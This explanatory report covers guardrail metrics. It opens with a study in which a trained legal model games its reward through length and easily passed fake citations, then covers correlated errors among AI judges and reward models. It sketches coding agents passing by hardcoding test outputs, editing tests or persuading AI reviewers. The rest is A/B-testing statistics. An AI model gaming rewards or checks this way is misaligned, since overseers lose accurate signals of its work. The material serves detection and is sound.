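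Sahoo and Shenk had built several tools to detect this sort of failure, with very different results. The Confidence Theater Score, which runs from 0 to 1, was supposed to show how lawyerly a response looked. It combined the same three features as the reward. Citations had the largest nominal weight, but the formula scaled the features so that one extra citation counted for only as much as 1.6 extra words. Responses ran to a hundred words or more and usually had no citations, so the score depended almost entirely on length. The correct two-word answer scored 0.445, and the long response that replaced it scored 0.988. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, almost all responses after training scored close to 0.99, and almost all were wrong.

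The score rose as accuracy fell, and someone watching it early in training might have taken the rise as a warning. But the score would also have risen if the model had been learning to give longer and better answers. By the end, every response scored near the ceiling, so the score couldn't separate good responses from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors.

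Sahoo and Shenk's citation check was easy to pass with fake citations. It accepted a case name if each party's name had at least three characters, and a fuller citation if the volume, page and year were within plausible ranges. An automatic extractor found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, and all 12 passed. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. Some of the others may be shortened forms of real cases, and they did not look them up, so the result doesn't show that the model invented all 12, only that the check would accept almost any name. They recommend looking citations up in a case-law database, which would make faking much harder. Even a perfect citation check would have missed the main harm here, because a response can cite real cases and still not answer the question.

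The "regret gap" was the tool that remained informative. It subtracts the scaled growth in correctness from the growth in the training reward, and it rose from zero to about 1.1 because the reward climbed while correctness did not. The size of that number is hard to interpret because Sahoo and Shenk set the scaling from the first tenth of training, assuming that reward and correctness were then moving together. In their own checkpoints from that period, accuracy was already falling, from 0.500 to 0.333.

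The version of correctness inside the regret gap was also insensitive. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The rates in the table imply that its average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.035, because the model had stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones. The share of responses with a readable answer would have been a far more sensitive guardrail, and it can be measured without knowing the right answers. But if training rewarded it, the model could fake it by writing "Answer: Yes" every time, so it would need to be used alongside accuracy.

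The experiment was small, with one model, one random seed and one set of weights. More importantly, responses could not exceed 256 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), and the instructions told the model to put its answer last. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which was more than the limit allowed, and responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. The model may therefore have run out of room before answering, rather than learned to avoid an answer. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would settle this, and that the model was exploiting the same reward either way. They also cannot tell whether its legal ability survived, because the accuracy of 0.657 rests on about 35 answers, and only one of five answers was right on the smaller test set. The Confidence Theater Score is still a poor guardrail, because it would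 have followed length in either case.

### Why a second detector may add little

The Confidence Theater Score shared its ingredients with the reward, so anyone reading the two formulas could have predicted the problem. Two measures can also fail together when they have nothing visible in common, and the cost of that is easy to calculate. Suppose two detectors each miss a share p of exploits, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0). The share that both miss is

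p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If two detectors each miss 10% of exploits and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of exploits. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second detector then catches only 45% of the exploits the first one missed, when the team might have expected 90%.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible when the detectors are AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli estimates that k judges are worth k / (1 +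 (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation. This gives about 2.2 votes for the nine models, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

Buying an agent and its AI judge from different companies helps, but they may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both the agent and the judge may therefore make their errors less independent. *Do Large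 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 models (84.3% correct) did worse than the best single model (90.5%).

With three or more detectors, even pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that two groups of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every member fails at once. All 67 models failed the same 5.2% of maths problems, over twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model fitted to every pair. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, the share was 7.9%.

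These studies measured mistakes on test questions when nobody was trying to fool the models, so the errors of two exploit detectors could be more or less correlated than the models' mistakes were. Research on reward models comes closer to gaming because it involves an optimiser that searches for errors.

### What happened with groups of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported encouraging early results against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The team trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a larger reward model to stand in for human judgement. One of their methods scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracted a penalty when the five disagreed. Both methods practically eliminated overoptimisation when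 the team generated up to 12,500 responses and kept the best-scoring one. When they trained the model against the scores, the methods reduced overoptimisation but also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one reward model gives the bad output a low score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found exploits that every reward model in the group scored highly. They trained their reward models on human preferences instead of another model's, which may partly explain why their results were less positive. They also compared a group of five reward models built from a single pretrained model with a group in which each had its own pretraining run. When the reward models were used to choose the best of several summaries, the choices of the group with separate pretraining runs beat the untuned model's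 summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the group built from one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The more varied group still missed some exploits. After training, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. A summariser trained for quality doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the source. Another, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. In each case, every reward model in the group rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves responses far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all of them make the same mistakes when they extrapolate. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a similar amplification,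 in which a judge's difference of degree becomes a rule in the model trained on it.

Using models from several developers has not solved the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four evaluators, which were the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on school maths problems improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

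In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) model each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus an error with two parts, one that differs between judges and one that all of them share. Averaging the scores shrinks the first part but not the second. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes a mathematical case for averaging, but its guarantee applies when the average is close to the true reward, which a large shared error would prevent.

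Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge gives a response 8 out of 10. The response may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge has overrated it by 3 points. Comparing the judges' scores can't distinguish these cases because the scores are the same in both. Disagreement between judges is a sign of the errors that averaging would have reduced anyway, so a team that treats agreement as reassurance will trust the scores in the most dangerous cases, where the judges share an error.

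Using several judges is still worthwhile. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, five judges picked the best of up to 32 attempts at each maths problem. On average, they chose a correct attempt 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did, and the scores of the chosen attempts were much less inflated. No more sophisticated way of combining the judges clearly beat a plain average. The test was narrow, since the model generating the attempts solved only 3% of the problems.

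To find a shared error, a team needs evidence of quality from outside the group. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge. Two AI judges may not be enough. When Afrin and Shihab compared two from different families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, so the outside evidence was least dependable for the work that is hardest to verify.

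### Guardrails for a coding agent

Suppose a company trains a coding agent and rewards it according to the share of visible tests its code passes. The company wants code that works and that other programmers can build on. The agent could game the reward by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or by editing the tests. Below is a comparison of five candidate guardrails.

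| Candidate | Moves with the harm, in the right direction | In time | Hard to fake | Independent of the visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that the visible tests run | No | Yes | No | No |
| Number of edits to test files | For one exploit only | Yes | No | Partly |
| Results on random inputs | Yes, if the stated rule is complete | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Review by another AI model | Often | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
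| Share of changes that programmers undo within 30 days | Yes, but noisily | No | Mostly | Yes |

The share of new code that the tests run would be a bad guardrail here, although it is a popular measure of how thorough tests are. Code that only recognises the test inputs may score 100%, because the tests run every line of it. Ordinary code often has branches for unusual cases that the tests never reach, so the measure could rise as the agent's work gets worse.

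Counting edits to test files immediately catches an agent that tampers with the tests directly. But the agent can evade the count by changing something the tests depend on, and the count also flags honest work, which sometimes requires new tests. Discarding the agent's edits to test files before scoring, as *FrogNano* does with its hidden tests, is simpler than counting them.

Checks on random inputs are the strongest of the five. For a sorting function, a program can generate thousands of lists and check that each output is in order and contains the same items as the input. An agent that has memorised the visible cases will fail, and passing requires something close to a working sorting function. Hidden tests have a similar advantage. An agent can still exploit an incomplete rule. If the program checks only that the output is in order, the agent can pass by returning an empty list. Many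 programming tasks also have no rule this simple, and the check has to run somewhere the agent can't alter it.

An AI reviewer is attractive for the remaining tasks because it can look for problems that nobody wrote a rule about. But it reads the agent's comments and explanations, which the agent can easily make persuasive. It may also share the agent's misunderstandings, as Kim and colleagues' work suggests, and so approve the same wrong solution. Before relying on the reviewer, the company should measure how much its detectors overlap. It could plant 200 known exploits in ordinary code and record which ones the reviewer and the random-input checks miss. If each misses 20 and the misses are independent, about 2 exploits will get past both. If 11 get past both, the correlation is about 0.5, and the reviewer adds much less than its own catch rate implies.

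Planted exploits are ones that the company has already thought of, so it should also have programmers examine some of the agent's highest-scoring solutions from late in training, which are the most likely to exploit any error that the detectors share. If training penalises whatever the reviewer flags, the company has to measure the overlap again, because the old counts came from an agent that was not penalised for being flagged.

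Data on the share of changes that programmers undo arrives too slowly to guide training, and programmers undo changes for many reasons unrelated to quality. It is still worth collecting because it doesn't depend on anything the tests or the AI reviewer measure. If the random-input results stay good for three months while programmers undo a growing share of the agent's changes, the company has reason to suspect that its faster guardrails are missing the same problem.

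## Setting the tolerance and testing for a breach

Once a team has chosen its guardrail metrics, it has to decide how large a fall in each one it will accept, and how to tell from noisy data whether a fall that large has occurred. A small or noisy experiment may find no statistically significant fall in a guardrail even when the harm is large, so the lack of a significant fall does not show that a change is safe to launch.

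*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on Microsoft's MSN.com in which page views per user rose by 0.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a 0.5% change often matters to the business on a site like MSN.com, and the team could not treat page views as unchanged. The confidence interval extended about 5% either way, and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change was 7.8% or more, so it could easily have missed a real fall of 3%.

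### What each test can show

Let δ be the true effect of a change on a metric where higher is better, and let m > 0 be the tolerance. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, H₀, and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely if H₀ were true.

| Test | H₀ | What rejecting H₀ shows |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | δ ≤ 0 | δ > 0, so the metric improved |
| Non-inferiority | δ ≤ −m | δ > −m, so any fall is smaller than the tolerance |
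| Inferiority | δ ≥ 0 | δ < 0, so the metric got worse |
| Breach | δ ≥ −m | δ < −m, so the metric fell by more than the tolerance |

People usually want a guardrail to treat a change as unacceptably harmful until the data show otherwise. A non-inferiority test does this, whereas an inferiority test starts from the assumption that the change is harmless.

With a tolerance of 0.5%, for example, a single 90% confidence interval gives the results of all four tests if each is one-sided with a 5% significance level.

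| 90% interval for δ | Evidence of harm? | Evidence that any harm is within tolerance? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0% to +0.8% | No | No | Too little data |
| −0.3% to +0.1% | No | Yes | Pass |
| −0.4% to −0.1% | Yes | Yes | Real loss, but within tolerance |
| −0.9% to −0.3% | Yes | No | Real loss, possibly a breach |
| −1.0% to −0.6% | Yes | No | Breach |

The shortcut would launch the change in the top row, where the guardrail may have fallen by twice the tolerance.

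The choice of test also affects how teams design their experiments. Suppose a change lowers a guardrail by 1%. In an experiment with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, an inferiority test detects the fall 99% of the time. With a sixteenth as many users, the standard error is 1 point and the test detects the fall only 26% of the time. A team that only has to avoid significant harm therefore has a better chance of launching if it runs small experiments. Non-inferiority tests reverse this incentive because small experiments give wide intervals, which usually fail.

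### Spotify's decision rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify's experimentation platform uses to recommend whether to launch a change. It has four kinds of metric. *Success metrics* are the ones the team hopes to improve, which makes them headline metrics in the terms used here. *Guardrail metrics* must not fall by more than a tolerance. *Deterioration metrics* should not get worse, but have no tolerance of their own. *Quality metrics* check whether the experiment itself worked properly. The platform recommends launching if and only if:

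- at least one success metric passes a superiority test;
- every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test;
- no success, guardrail or deterioration metric shows significant harm in an inferiority test;
- no quality test finds a problem.

In one example, a change is meant to increase the minutes people spend listening to music. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case people just switch from podcasts to music. The share of users who have a crash is a deterioration metric, and the quality test checks the number of users in each of the two groups.

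The rule tests each guardrail for both non-inferiority and inferiority because teams set their own tolerances and may set them too wide. Suppose a change worsens a guardrail metric by 0.3%, the tolerance is 0.5%, and the standard error is 0.075 percentage points. The change passes the non-inferiority test about 85% of the time, but the inferiority test flags it about 99% of the time. This protects against careless tolerances, but with enough data the rule will reject nearly any change that causes a real loss, so a team willing to accept a 0.3% loss will have to overrule the recommendation.

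Metrics that get only an inferiority test have weaker protection. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find harm in such a test is not evidence that harm is absent. They defend the test on the practical grounds that experimenters without statistical training don't have to choose a tolerance for each of these metrics, and that the company will still notice a major decline.

### Errors when there are several guardrails

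People who run many tests at once usually make each one stricter, because every test is another chance of a false positive. Success metrics need this correction, since an improvement in any one of them counts as a success. With S success metrics and an overall significance level α, each superiority test should use α/S.

Guardrail tests don't need a correction for multiple comparisons, because a change has to pass all of them. Suppose a change does unacceptable harm to podcast minutes and leaves four other guardrails alone. It can launch only if the podcast test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other four tests as well can only lower its chance of launching.

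Requiring a change to pass every guardrail can also block harmless changes. A test's *power* is its chance of rejecting H₀ when H₀ is false by a stated amount. For a guardrail, this is the chance that a change with no effect passes. If five guardrails are independent and each has 80% power, a harmless change passes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Teams would then abandon two-thirds of their harmless changes or learn to ignore the guardrails.

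Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable chance of wrongly failing a harmless change, β, by the number of guardrails, G. Each test then needs power of 1 − β/G, which is 96% when β = 20% and G = 5. Each test wrongly fails a harmless change 4% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the five does is at most 5 × 4% = 20%, however the metrics are correlated. If the metrics are independent, a harmless change passes all five tests 82% of the time.

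More power requires more users. The number needed is proportional to

(z₁₋α + z_power)² / m²

where z₁₋α and z_power are quantiles of the normal distribution. At a one-sided 5% level, going from 80% to 96% power multiplies the sample by (1.645 + 1.751)² / (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 1.86.

| Guardrails | Chance that a harmless change passes all, at 80% power each | Power each test needs | Sample compared with one guardrail |
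|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 1.39 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 1.86 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 2.21 |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 2.55 |

The second column assumes independence, and the last assumes equally noisy metrics with the same tolerance. The required sample grows slowly with the number of guardrails, but halving the tolerance quadruples it.

If the team also requires a success metric to improve, the divisor becomes G + 1 because the change must pass one more test. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a change that improved every success metric and harmed no guardrail, using ten independent metrics (five guardrails and five success metrics). The change passed the full decision rule only 25.5% of the time without corrections and 85.9% of the time with them. When guardrails are strongly correlated, the correction requires more users than necessary. With correlations of 0.99, a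 harmless change passed all five guardrails 76.5% of the time without the correction.

Inferiority tests have the opposite problem from guardrail tests, because a single alarm blocks a launch. If a company runs 20 independent inferiority tests at the 5% level on a harmless change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the 5% among the tests, so that each runs at 0.25%, lowers this chance to about 5% but makes each test less likely to detect real harm. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a given fall at the 5% level has only a 37% chance at 0.25%, so a company shouldn't test every number it records. Any metric where a fall would be serious should be a guardrail, with a tolerance and enough users to test it.

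The argument that guardrails need no stricter significance level applies only when a team tests a single change once. If the change's true harm equals the tolerance and the team keeps reworking it without reducing that harm, the change has a 5% chance of passing each new experiment. After ten attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is 40%.

Choosing among many options causes a similar problem, because the one that looks best is often one whose errors happened to be favourable. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, simulated a ride-hailing platform that chose which New York City zones should get driver incentives, with a limit on lost trips in underserved zones. Incentives in one zone can draw drivers away from neighbouring zones. When the platform relied on its best estimate for each option, 16% of its choices broke the limit.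 When it used confidence bounds that hold for all the options at once and allow for bias in the estimates, only 2 of 3,571 choices broke the limit, but it made no change in about a quarter of the runs.

### Checking the experiment itself

These calculations are valid only if the two groups are comparable. The standard check is for *sample ratio mismatch*, a difference between the planned and actual split of users that is too large to be chance. Suppose a site plans an even split of a million users and finds 502,000 in the control group and 498,000 in the group with the change. Although the imbalance is small, chance alone would produce one at least this large only about 6 times in 100,000.

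Leaving people out of the data can also hide a breach. Suppose the change made the page crash for 4,000 people before the site could record them, and they had no other activity. Leaving them out raises the changed group's average activity by 0.8%, enough to hide a fall that exceeds a 0.5% tolerance.

The error can also make a good change look bad. When MSN increased the number of slides at the top of its home page from 12 to 16, engagement seemed to fall, and the group with more slides had fewer users than expected. Dmitriev and colleagues report that some users had become so active that the site's filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. After the team adjusted the filter, the results showed a large increase in engagement.

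Individual metrics can have the same fault even when the groups of users match. Dmitriev and colleagues give page load time as a typical guardrail, and describe an MSN experiment in which it rose by 8.32% after a one-line change that opened links in a new tab. Pages had not become slower, but the mix of page loads had changed. People in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, and these reloads were quick because the browser had saved the page. People whose links opened in a new tab had no need to reload the home page, so the average lost many of its fastest cases. The clue was that the changed group had 7.8% fewer page loads. A team that uses an average or a ratio as a guardrail should always look at the numerator and denominator separately.

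### Choosing the tolerance

Medical trials use non-inferiority tests when a new treatment may have another advantage, such as fewer side effects, that would justify a small loss of effectiveness. *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) explains that researchers set the margin for this loss in advance, and that historical data and doctors' experience are vital to choosing it. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) says that the choice depends on both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement. A team setting a guardrail's tolerance can use statistics to calculate how many users the test needs, but must use its own judgement to decide how much harm is acceptable.

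A product team can start by calculating the loss that would cancel the expected gain. Suppose a change should bring in an extra $2 million a year, and each 1% fall in the number of returning users costs $4 million. A fall of 0.5% would cancel the gain, so the tolerance should be well below 0.5%. The calculation is rough, but it forces people to discuss the trade-off before they know the result.

A tolerance of zero turns the non-inferiority test into a superiority test. The change would have to show an improvement in the guardrail to pass, so a change with no effect would pass only 5% of the time.

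The effect of a tolerance also depends on whether it is absolute or relative. If 0.2% of users have a crash each week, an absolute tolerance of 0.1 percentage points allows crashes to rise by half, whereas a relative tolerance of 0.1% allows almost no rise.

### Ways to get a harmful change through

Teams usually can't get more users on request, so they may be tempted to widen the tolerance instead. Going from one guardrail to five requires 1.86 times the sample, but widening every tolerance from 0.5% to 0.68% gives each test 96% power with the original number of users. The records won't show whether anybody decided that a 0.68% loss was acceptable. It would be more honest to keep the 0.5% tolerance and say that the experiment is too small to test it. Teams can also avoid the larger sample by leaving a metric off the list of guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues find that experimenters hesitate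 to make some metrics guardrails because of the sample they would need. If people still look at those metrics when they decide, the company takes the same risk without controlling it.

Teams can also influence the result by choosing when to end an experiment. Dmitriev and colleagues describe two experiments planned for two weeks, one at Bing that reached significance after the first week and one at Xbox that had not reached it by the end. They say it would be wrong to stop the first early or extend the second, because every extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. In a non-inferiority test, a false positive means that a harmful change passes. But a company can't wait two weeks to find out that a change is driving users away. A sensible compromise, which Schultzberg and colleagues use in their simulations, is to check for harm throughout the experiment with tests that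 allow for repeated looks, and to test for non-inferiority only once, at the planned end.

A team can also pick the week. A guardrail on late deliveries that passes in a quiet February says little about December.

Averages can hide a breach even when nobody has chosen a convenient period. Bing tested a new ad placement system meant to raise revenue while keeping the number of ads about the same. Revenue rose by 2.3%, and the number of ads per page fell by 0.6%. But Dmitriev and colleagues explain that the fall came from pages people had reloaded with the back button. On the pages people saw first, which mattered more, the number of ads rose by 0.3%, so Bing concluded that the change had not met its goal. Similarly, if a change lowers a metric by 2% among the tenth of users who encounter it, the average across all users falls by only 0.2%.

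### Small losses that add up

Even with reasonable tolerances and sound tests, many small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose a company launches 20 changes in a year, and each lowers a guardrail metric by 0.3%, well within a tolerance of 0.5%. By the end of the year, the metric has fallen by about 5.8% (1 − 0.997²⁰).

Losses like these are hard to notice, partly because teams have good reasons to launch changes that seem to do nothing. Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* says it is not unusual for teams at the online marketplace to adopt changes with little or no measured effect, as long as they don't hurt key metrics. Some of these changes prepare for later improvements, and design reviews or user research support others.

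Adding up the results of the 20 experiments would understate the total loss. If each non-inferiority test has 96% power, a change with a true loss of 0.3% passes about 39% of the time, and it tends to pass when random error makes it look better than it is. Among the changes that pass, the average measured loss is only about 0.15%. The measured losses would therefore add up to about 3%, roughly half the true total. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes this bias, called the *winner's curse*, in its usual setting, where companies overestimate the benefits of the changes they launch because they use the same data to choose the changes and to measure them. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) removes the bias by splitting each experiment's data, using one part to choose the winning version and another to measure its effect.

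Stricter tolerances would reduce the loss but require more users. To limit the yearly loss to about 2%, the company would need a tolerance of 0.1% for each of its 20 launches, which would take 25 times as many users per experiment.

A long-term *holdout group* is a more practical way to find the loss. The company randomly chooses a small share of users, typically 1–5% according to Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?*, and gives them none of the year's changes, while everyone else gets each change as it launches. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of the changes, including any interactions between them. If the holdout group is more engaged than everyone else, the changes have made the product worse overall (Spotify, *What is a Holdout Group?*).

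A small holdout group can detect this kind of loss. Comparing 2% of users with the other 98% gives a standard error about 3.6 times as large as splitting the same users evenly. But the total loss of 5.8% is about 19 times as large as the 0.3% loss that each experiment had to detect, so it is much easier to distinguish from noise.

Companies differ in how long they keep a holdout group. According to Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, most product teams on Facebook's main app hold back 1–5% of users for six months, in line with their performance reviews, then start again with a new group. Etsy excludes 8% of its traffic from all experiments for a quarter. It then gives half of this group all the quarter's changes at once and compares the two halves for several weeks. Etsy's method produces two equal groups with the same history, but the changes have only those few weeks to take effect,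 so it is less suited to detecting harms that appear slowly.

A holdout group shows the total loss but not which changes caused it, and it can miss losses if other launches improved the same metric. Holdout users miss out on real improvements for months, and every team has to remember to exclude them. A change can still affect these users, for example when their friends use it and produce different content, which shrinks the measured difference. Etsy has found its holdout results quite noisy, and says a separate holdout for each page would make them more coherent but fragment the analysis. Despite these problems, a company that launches many changes a year needs some such measurement, because a per-launch tolerance does not limit the number of launches.

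### Harms that arrive after the experiment ends

Most online experiments last two weeks or less, according to a survey of 13 organisations cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, most of whom didn't think it was common for an effect to change direction later. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This is reassuring, though two months is still short, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also end obviously bad experiments early, so they have less data on how harmful effects develop.

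Reversals are more common with a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality, aggressive efforts to make money from games, and some pricing experiments. Facebook, for example, gave a random group of users a ranking system with fewer rules against low-quality content. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active overall. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) describes a test in which display ads on a home page raised net revenue per user by 2.2% after two weeks, and the development team began to build them in. By three months, the version without the ads was clearly ahead.

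Guardrails can reject good changes when the short-term effect differs from the long-term one. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

More often, a harm keeps its direction but grows. Participants in the workshop said that on social media, a ranking change can take around a month to reach half of its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady exponential rate, only about 29% of it will have appeared after two weeks. A company that wants to limit the long-run loss to 0.5% would therefore need a two-week tolerance of about 0.15%, and nearly 12 times as many users as it would need to test a 0.5% tolerance. The effects of advertising changes can take even longer to appear. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the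 number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months, so a loss of 0.3% at two months could later exceed a 0.5% tolerance.

The workshop's participants concluded that nothing fully replaces a well-run long-term experiment, but a company can't run one for every change. *SQR* (2018), which sets out principles for rolling out changes, observes that most long-term holdouts for a single feature end without teaching anyone anything. It recommends them only when there is a strong reason to think that people will respond differently over time. The known reversals and slow effects suggest looking first at changes to content quality, advertising and pricing. For those changes, it makes sense to keep a small group of users on the old version after launch, and to set the date of the next guardrail test before the first one ends.

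## Deciding what to do when the headline rises and a guardrail falls

A statistical test can show that a guardrail has fallen, but somebody still has to decide whether the gain on the headline metric is worth the loss. Suppose a holiday-rental site stops showing hosts' house rules on its checkout page. Fewer guests have second thoughts, so bookings rise, but review ratings fall because some guests arrive with a dog and find that the host doesn't allow dogs. The company judges the checkout team on bookings, so the team wants to launch the change.

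The company could settle this in three ways. It could use an automatic veto, which blocks any change that breaches a guardrail's tolerance. It could use an agreed exchange rate to convert the fall in ratings into money, and launch the change if the total is positive. Or it could escalate the decision to people who aren't responsible for bookings.

### Automatic vetoes

A veto is fast and hard to argue with, which matters most when the harm is severe. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a system that regularly tested live experiments for harm, emailed the owners of those doing badly, and automatically shut down those with a more severe effect on key metrics. Airbnb built a near-real-time system for the first 24 hours of an experiment. In *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues say 24 hours is long enough to catch major problems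 before fuller results arrive.

A veto is poorly suited to smaller harms. A fall in ratings has no consequences for the checkout team until it reaches the tolerance, so the team has no reason to avoid a fall that stays just inside the limit. Beyond that point, the veto blocks a change no matter how much it raises bookings, so the company loses some trade-offs it would have wanted.

Vetoes also tend to weaken with use. If false alarms are common, teams ask for exceptions, and the company ends up with an escalation process that nobody designed. The person who grants or refuses the exceptions may well be the manager responsible for bookings. A veto works best for harms that no plausible gain would justify, such as exposing customers' payment details, because nobody should be asking for an exception.

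### An exchange rate for Bing's site links

An exchange rate puts the gain and the loss in the same units:

net value = ΔR + k·ΔU

ΔR is the change in yearly revenue, ΔU is the percentage change in a measure of user engagement, and k is the value of one percentage point of that measure.

Bing faced this trade-off when it let advertisers add links beneath an ad to particular pages of their sites. It aimed to raise average revenue per user without degrading key engagement metrics. The links raised revenue but made those metrics worse, probably because the ads took up more vertical space. Bing then showed fewer ads per query on average to recover the space. According to Kohavi, the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

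Kohavi gives no exchange rate and no figures for the first version. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation would work.

| | Links added | Links added, fewer ads |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue per year | $60m | $40m |
| Change in user measure | −0.4% | 0% |
| Net value if 1% is worth $30m | $48m | $40m |
| Net value if 1% is worth $100m | $20m | $40m |
| Net value if 1% is worth $200m | −$20m | $40m |

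The first version is worth launching if 1% of the user measure is worth less than $150 million, but it beats the second version only if 1% is worth less than $50 million. Executives who disagree about whether 1% is worth $60 million or $140 million can still agree to launch the second version, since both figures are above $50 million. Decision-makers often need to know only which side of a break-even point the rate falls on.

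If nobody had thought of the second version, a company using an exchange rate of $100 million would have launched the first one and gained $20 million. The first version failed Bing's actual criterion, which gave the team a reason to look for something better. A veto can therefore cost less than it seems to if the team can redesign the change, whereas an exchange rate can lead the team to accept a mediocre trade and stop looking.

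Noise in the guardrail also has a larger effect than people may expect, because the exchange rate multiplies it. Suppose the standard errors are $5 million for revenue and 0.15 percentage points for the user measure, and the two errors are independent. At $100 million per 1%, the user measure's standard error is worth $15 million, so the combined standard error is about $16 million. The 90% interval for the first version's net value then runs from about −$6 million to $46 million. Ignoring the noise in the user measure would give an interval of $12 million to $28 million and make the net value look safely positive.

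The rate should apply to the lasting loss, which may be much larger than the loss measured in a two-week test. If only 29% of the effect appeared in two weeks, as in the earlier example of slow-building effects on social media, the 0.4% fall would grow to about 1.4%. At $100 million per 1%, the first version would then lose a net $78 million a year, assuming the revenue gain stayed the same.

An exchange rate is also easy to abuse. A team that chooses k after seeing the results can pick $149 million and launch. Even a rate chosen in good faith holds only for small changes, since losing a tenth of the site's users could do much more than ten times the damage of losing a hundredth. With a fixed rate and no floor, enough revenue will justify any fall in the guardrail. People may also reasonably refuse to put a dollar value on some harms, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking medication.

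### Escalation at Airbnb

One option is to escalate the change so that people can judge the trade-off. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) summarises Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara's account of a system for changes that improve one team's metrics but may harm another's. A change that fails any of three guardrails goes to the affected teams and other stakeholders for further analysis.

- The *impact* guardrail fails if the measured fall in a metric, in percentage terms, is larger than a threshold t.
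- The *power* guardrail fails if the standard error is too large a fraction of t. InfoQ gives the example of requiring it to be below 0.8t.
- The *stat sig negative* guardrail fails if there is any statistically significant fall, however small. Airbnb can use it for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

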